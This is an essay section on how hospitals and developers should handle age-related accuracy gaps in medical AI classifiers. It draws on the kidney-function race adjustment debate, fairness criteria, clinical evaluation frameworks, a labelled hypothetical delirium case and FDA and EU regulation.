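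Suppose a developer has too few old patients to train a good model on them alone. That model is wrong for 29% of old patients, while the shared model is wrong for 27% and the model trained on young patients for 35%. Old patients have no reason to prefer the young patients' model to their own, but they would be better off with the shared one. The developer should use the shared model for old patients and keep the separate model for young patients if it works better for them than the shared one. The age gap might grow, but neither group would be worse off than with the shared model.

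Envy-freeness works well as a goal when the accuracy gap comes from natural differences between ages. An old patient might wish that her pneumonia were as easy to see as a 40-year-old's, but she has no reason to want the 40-year-olds' classifier if it would be worse at finding her disease. Irreducible error therefore doesn't violate envy-freeness, but giving her a model that works less well for her than another age group's does.

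Its weakness is that it compares only the models a developer has already built. If the developer included very few old patients, both the shared model and the young patients' model might be very inaccurate for them. A slightly better model for old patients would then meet both conditions. A minimum rate would catch this failure because it doesn't depend on the other models.

A group can also benefit on average while some of its members do worse. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* measures this by counting the people for whom the assigned model does no worse than the shared model or any of the other models. Suppose separate models correct 30 of the shared model's mistakes among 1,000 old patients but introduce 20 new ones. The group gets 10 more correct answers overall, but 20 patients get a wrong answer that the shared model would have got right. Almost any change to a classifier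 harms someone in this way, so requiring no harm to any individual would block most improvements.

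## What should be done when the cause of a gap cannot be settled?

A hospital often has to decide whether to use a classifier before anyone knows why it works less well at some ages. If the hospital treats an avoidable gap as biological, patients keep getting worse care than they need to. If it treats a biological gap as bias, it may harm patients by "correcting" the classifier, for example by removing age information that a diagnosis needs. Kidney specialists had to make a similar choice about race while the evidence was still in dispute.

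### Race adjustment in kidney tests

The usual estimates of kidney function rely on creatinine, whose level depends on muscle as well as on the kidneys. A formula published in 1999 multiplied the estimate by about 1.2 if the patient was Black, and its 2009 successor used 1.159. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces the 1.159 to the data behind the 2009 formula, in which Black participants' measured kidney function was on average 15.9% higher than that of other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex.

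The researchers who developed the 1999 formula attributed the difference to Black people having more muscle on average. Mohottige and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak, because the studies cited used unrepresentative samples and had no validated way to measure muscle. Staff in the 1999 study also assigned participants' race themselves, probably by looking at their skin, and the analysis counted Hispanic and Asian participants as white.

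The multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. In the United States, patients can join the transplant waiting list when their estimate falls to 20. Multiplying an estimate of 18 by 1.159 gives 20.9, so a Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 had to become sicker to qualify. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* found that without the multiplier, Black patients would have reached the threshold a median of 1.9 years sooner. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculated that dropping the multiplier would classify 981,038 more Black adults as having chronic kidney disease.

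Critics objected that doctors had accepted a biological explanation without good evidence, and that this harmed a group with two to four times the usual rate of kidney failure. But dropping the multiplier lowered estimates of Black patients' kidney function, which could lead doctors to give them too little chemotherapy or to withhold metformin, a diabetes drug. In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, Paul Williams (2023) argues that the old formulas led to the same treatment advice for Black and other patients with the same measured kidney function. He also cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose a chronic kidney disease diagnosis under the replacement formula.

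Studies of accuracy didn't resolve the dispute. In the study of transplant eligibility, estimates matched measured kidney function better without the multiplier. An earlier study of the same group of patients had found the opposite.

In 2021, after comparing 26 approaches, a task force from two US kidney organizations recommended a formula without race and wider use of cystatin C, a blood marker that depends less on muscle. The national transplant network (OPTN) required race-neutral estimates from July 27, 2022, according to its *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race inclusive eGFR calculations*. Black patients already on the list could later claim the waiting time they would have had without the multiplier.

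This correction came too late for some patients. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* reports that 21,119 candidates were credited with a median of 1.7 years of waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025, and that transplants among Black candidates rose. But in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, only 109 of one hospital's 274 eligible patients received credit. Another 104 didn't have the laboratory records they needed, and nine had died.

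### Is age like race in this case?

The 2021 formula for estimating kidney function excludes race but still includes age. Under the 2009 formula, an 80-year-old's estimate is about 24% lower than a 40-year-old's with the same creatinine, sex and race. People usually lose muscle as they age, so the same creatinine level suggests that an older person's kidneys are filtering less.

The case for including age in the formula is stronger than the case for including race. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* describes age and sex as biological variables, and race as a sociopolitical construct whose definition changes over time. Unlike age, "Black" may mean different things in Paris and Chicago. The race multiplier also made doctors less likely to diagnose kidney disease in Black patients. The age adjustment makes them more likely to diagnose it in old people,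 so if it is wrong, the more likely harm is an unnecessary diagnosis.

Even so, both adjustments are partly proxies for muscle mass, which varies widely among people of the same age or race. The formula may overestimate kidney function in a frail 80-year-old and underestimate it in a muscular one. Measuring cystatin C along with creatinine helps in both cases. Mohottige and colleagues report that estimates were wrong by more than 30% in 12.8% of people when the formula used creatinine alone, compared with 8.5% when it used both markers.

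Not every effect of age is biological, even if age is called a biological variable. Some links between age and diagnosis arise because doctors test old people less, as in the earlier examples.

### Who should have to prove what?

The burden of proof should depend on what someone wants to do about the gap. A developer who wants to leave it alone, on the grounds that it reflects a genuine clinical difference, should have to give evidence for that explanation. If a critic wants to change the classifier in a way that makes it worse for other patients, they should have to show that the change will do enough good to justify the harm.

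The developer is better placed than patients to investigate because it has the training data, can test other versions of the model and earns money from selling it. An 85-year-old with a missed diagnosis has none of these advantages and may never learn that the classifier was wrong. The developer also has a reason to accept a clinical explanation too easily, since it can then stop working on the problem. Hoche and colleagues let developers decide, with advice from clinicians, which gaps are clinical. A hospital would be wise to have someone independent of the developer review that judgement.

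When the cause of a gap can't be settled, the developer should carry out the practical checks, publish the results and show that patients in the worse-served age group do better with the classifier than without it. Requiring certainty about the cause would be unreasonable, because records alone often can't distinguish the possible causes, and it could keep a useful classifier from patients of every age. Roller and colleagues point out that a biased model with clear warnings may still help where doctors have no other decision support.

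Investigating a gap can be worthwhile even if bias is the less likely explanation. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 30% chance that a gap is avoidable, and that by closing it the hospital would find 30 more cases a year in old patients. If the hospital is willing to pay $5,000 to find a case, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 30 × $5,000, or $45,000 a year. A $60,000 investigation would recover its cost in 16 months, assuming it reveals the cause and the correction is cheap.

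With the same odds, forcing error rates to be equal can be expected to miss more cases than it finds. Suppose that equalizing them would find the 30 extra cases if the gap is avoidable, but would miss 40 more cases in young patients and find no more in older patients if the gap is biological. The expected gain is 9 cases a year and the expected loss is 28. The hospital should investigate the gap, but it shouldn't equalize the error rates yet.

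A second test for older patients whom the classifier clears can find pneumonia that it missed, whether because of poor training data or because old scars obscured the disease. The test will cost money and may have risks, but the hospital can judge these without knowing why the gap exists.

Hospitals should also keep a record of each patient's score and the classifier version that produced it. If researchers later find that the gap was avoidable, the hospital can trace the patients who may need another examination. The transplant patients without laboratory records are an example of what can happen when records are missing.

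### Frameworks for clinical teams

Hoche and colleagues give the most detailed instructions for deciding which gaps to correct. They ask developers to look first for likely sources of bias and choose a measure that suits the medical task. Developers then consider whether the gap is statistically significant, how large it is, how many patients it affects and how much harm the errors could do. If they decide to correct it, they choose between narrowing the gap and improving results for the worst-served group. A correction shouldn't push the model below the standard of care. If no acceptable correction exists, the hospital should use the model only for patients it works well for, or not use it at all.

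They applied these steps to their model for circulatory failure in intensive care, which missed a larger share of cases in patients under 65. They considered this acceptable in principle because younger patients face a lower risk of serious harm when the model is wrong. That reasoning is open to challenge, because circulatory failure is dangerous at any age and a younger patient who dies of it usually loses more years of life. They also accepted the gap without establishing its cause, so they may have missed a simple correction.

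Finding the cause did help neurological patients, whose drugs kept their blood pressure above the limit used to define circulatory failure. The researchers raised that limit by 10 millimetres of mercury for these patients, and the share of cases the model caught rose from 48% to 63%. Adjusting the scores and training separate models had not helped. But the new definition changed which events counted as circulatory failure, so some of the rise may come from counting different cases.

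A silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but doctors don't see its answers, is especially useful when the cause of a gap is unknown. The hospital can measure the gap in its own patients and collect better diagnoses without letting the model's mistakes affect anyone's care. Silent trials are one stage of JustEFAB, a framework published by McCradden and colleagues in 2023 that covers a model from design to use on patients. Because a silent trial can't test how doctors would respond to the answers, JustEFAB also includes a later clinical evaluation.

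Roller and colleagues want each model to come with something like the leaflet in a medicine packet, giving users its performance in each subgroup, the make-up of its training data and a warning about groups with too few patients. They add that this information must not become an excuse for leaving a biased model as it is.

Their own results show that such a leaflet would need careful wording. They tested a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency and describe a very strong drop in performance for patients over 85 in the two most urgent categories. Of the patients over 85 whom the model placed in the most urgent category, 16% belonged there, compared with 21% for all ages. But the model caught 88% of the patients over 85 who belonged in that category, slightly more than the 86% for all ages. In the second most urgent category, it caught fewer of the oldest patients, 44% compared with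 53% for all ages. In addition, about 30% of the urgency labels in the data were wrong, so even precise figures for each age group could mislead doctors.

A hospital could combine these frameworks by using a silent trial to measure the gap, following Hoche and colleagues' steps to decide whether to correct it, and giving staff a leaflet about any gap that remains. Neither Hoche and colleagues nor Roller and colleagues say how much evidence a team needs before it concludes that a gap reflects a clinical difference, so the hospital would have to set that standard itself.

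### A worked case

Suppose a hospital is considering a program that detects delirium in emergency patients. Delirium is sudden confusion, often caused by acute illness, and is common in older hospital patients. When tested on the hospital's past records, the program flagged 40 of 50 patients with delirium aged 65 to 79 (80%), but only 30 of 50 aged 80 and over (60%). The hospital's figures in this example are invented.

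The team first checks the sample size. With 50 cases in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap runs from about 2 to 38 points, so the gap is probably real but could be very small or very large.

Next, the team checks the labels, which came from doctors' recorded diagnoses. *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* (Khan and Khan, 2026) describes a study in which emergency doctors missed 76% of delirium cases in older adults. Quiet patients are especially easy to miss because they may seem just tired or withdrawn. The hospital therefore runs a silent trial in which specially trained nurses assess a random sample of 600 patients in each age group, without seeing the program's answers or the doctors' diagnoses.

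The nurses find delirium in 60 of the younger patients and 150 of the older ones. The program had flagged 42 of the 60 (70%) and 78 of the 150 (52%). It therefore misses more cases at both ages than the old records suggested, probably because doctors had recorded mainly the obvious ones. The gap between the age groups is still 18 percentage points, so faulty labels don't explain most of it.

The team then compares the program with doctors who saw the same patients. The doctors recognized 24 of the 60 younger cases (40%) and 45 of the 150 older ones (30%). Like the program, they did worse with the older group, which suggests that delirium is harder to recognize in older patients. But the doctors and the program may have lacked the same information, such as how the patient normally behaves. The comparison is more useful for deciding whether to use the program, which found more cases than the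 doctors in both age groups.

The team then looks for factors that age might be a proxy for, such as dense tissue in breast imaging, or scars or other illnesses in chest X-rays. For delirium, frailty and dementia are obvious candidates. Khan and Khan write that these are "not merely demographic variables", because they can affect a patient's risk of delirium and the form it takes. The team divides the cases by whether the patient already had dementia.

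| Delirium cases flagged by the program | Aged 65 to 79 | Aged 80 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with dementia | 5 of 12 (42%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |
| Patients without dementia | 37 of 48 (77%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| All patients | 42 of 60 (70%) | 78 of 150 (52%) |

Most of the age gap comes from dementia. If only 20% of the older cases had dementia, as in the younger group, the program would catch 64% of them, and the gap would shrink from 18 points to 6. With so few cases, those 6 points could be due to chance.

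A warning about age would mislead doctors, because the program is much less reliable for a 70-year-old with dementia than for an 85-year-old without it. Dementia makes delirium harder to detect because someone has to distinguish a sudden change from long-standing confusion. Khan and Khan note that this requires knowing how the patient usually thinks and behaves, which doctors often learn from family. The program doesn't have that information, so it may not be possible to reduce its errors with its present inputs, but a phone call to a relative might prevent some of them.

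The team still can't say how much of the program's weakness in dementia is avoidable, but it can compare ways of using the program. The sample included 300 people with dementia, 102 of whom had delirium. The program flagged 41 of these 102 and raised 20 false alarms. The table shows what would happen to the 300 people under each policy, assuming a brief bedside test finds 80% of delirium cases.

| Policy for patients with dementia | Bedside tests | Delirium cases found, of 102 |
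|---|---|---|
| Don't use the program, and rely on doctors | 0 | 22 |
| Use the program as it is | 0 | 41 |
| Warn staff, who then test half of the patients it clears | about 120 | about 65 |
| Don't use the program, and test everyone | 300 | 82 |
| Use the program, and test everyone it clears | 239 | 90 |

The last policy finds the most cases and raises the share of all delirium cases found to about 80% in both age groups, without making the program less accurate for anyone. If each test takes five minutes, the 239 tests would take about 20 hours of staff time and find 49 more cases. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because cases that the program misses may also be harder to recognize at the bedside.

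Excluding people with dementia from the program without offering them another test would be the worst choice for them. Khan and Khan warn that models must not treat frailty or dementia as a reason to limit care, and a hospital that excluded patients this way could make the same mistake. A warning is better, but its value depends on how often busy staff act on it.

The hospital could start with the last policy and ask the developer to add information about patients' usual behaviour. If the new version then found delirium equally well in people with and without dementia, that would suggest much of the gap was avoidable. The hospital should repeat the silent trial before relying on the new version. In one review that Khan and Khan describe, delirium models had a median AUC of 0.85 in tests on existing records, but the models tested on outside data had a median of 0.75.

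### What regulators ask for

The hospital could do this work faster if the developer had already published results by age. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates many medical classifiers as devices, advised manufacturers in 2017 to check whether device study results differ by age and to report important differences. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommends using test data that represent the intended patients and reporting results separately for subgroups, including age groups. The draft also includes an example of a model card, a short summary of how a model works and performs, similar to the leaflet that Roller and colleagues want.

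FDA guidance is advice, and manufacturers may meet the underlying legal requirements in other ways. A manufacturer can also seek approval for adults only, which removes the need to show that the device works in children. Doctors may still use the device on a child without any evidence of how accurate it is at that age.

The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical classifiers, to use sufficiently representative data and look for biases that could affect people's health. Roller and colleagues note that the instructions for use must also state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups.

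These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Meanwhile, manufacturers must still show under EU device law that a classifier performs as intended in the patients it is meant for.

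Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act sets a maximum age gap or requires a manufacturer to prove what caused one. A classifier could meet the reporting requirements while missing far more disease in old people, as long as the manufacturer disclosed this and the regulator accepted that the benefits outweighed the risks. Hospitals can require more when they buy a classifier, such as sensitivity and specificity for each age band, the number of patients behind each figure, and an account of how the developer checked the labels.
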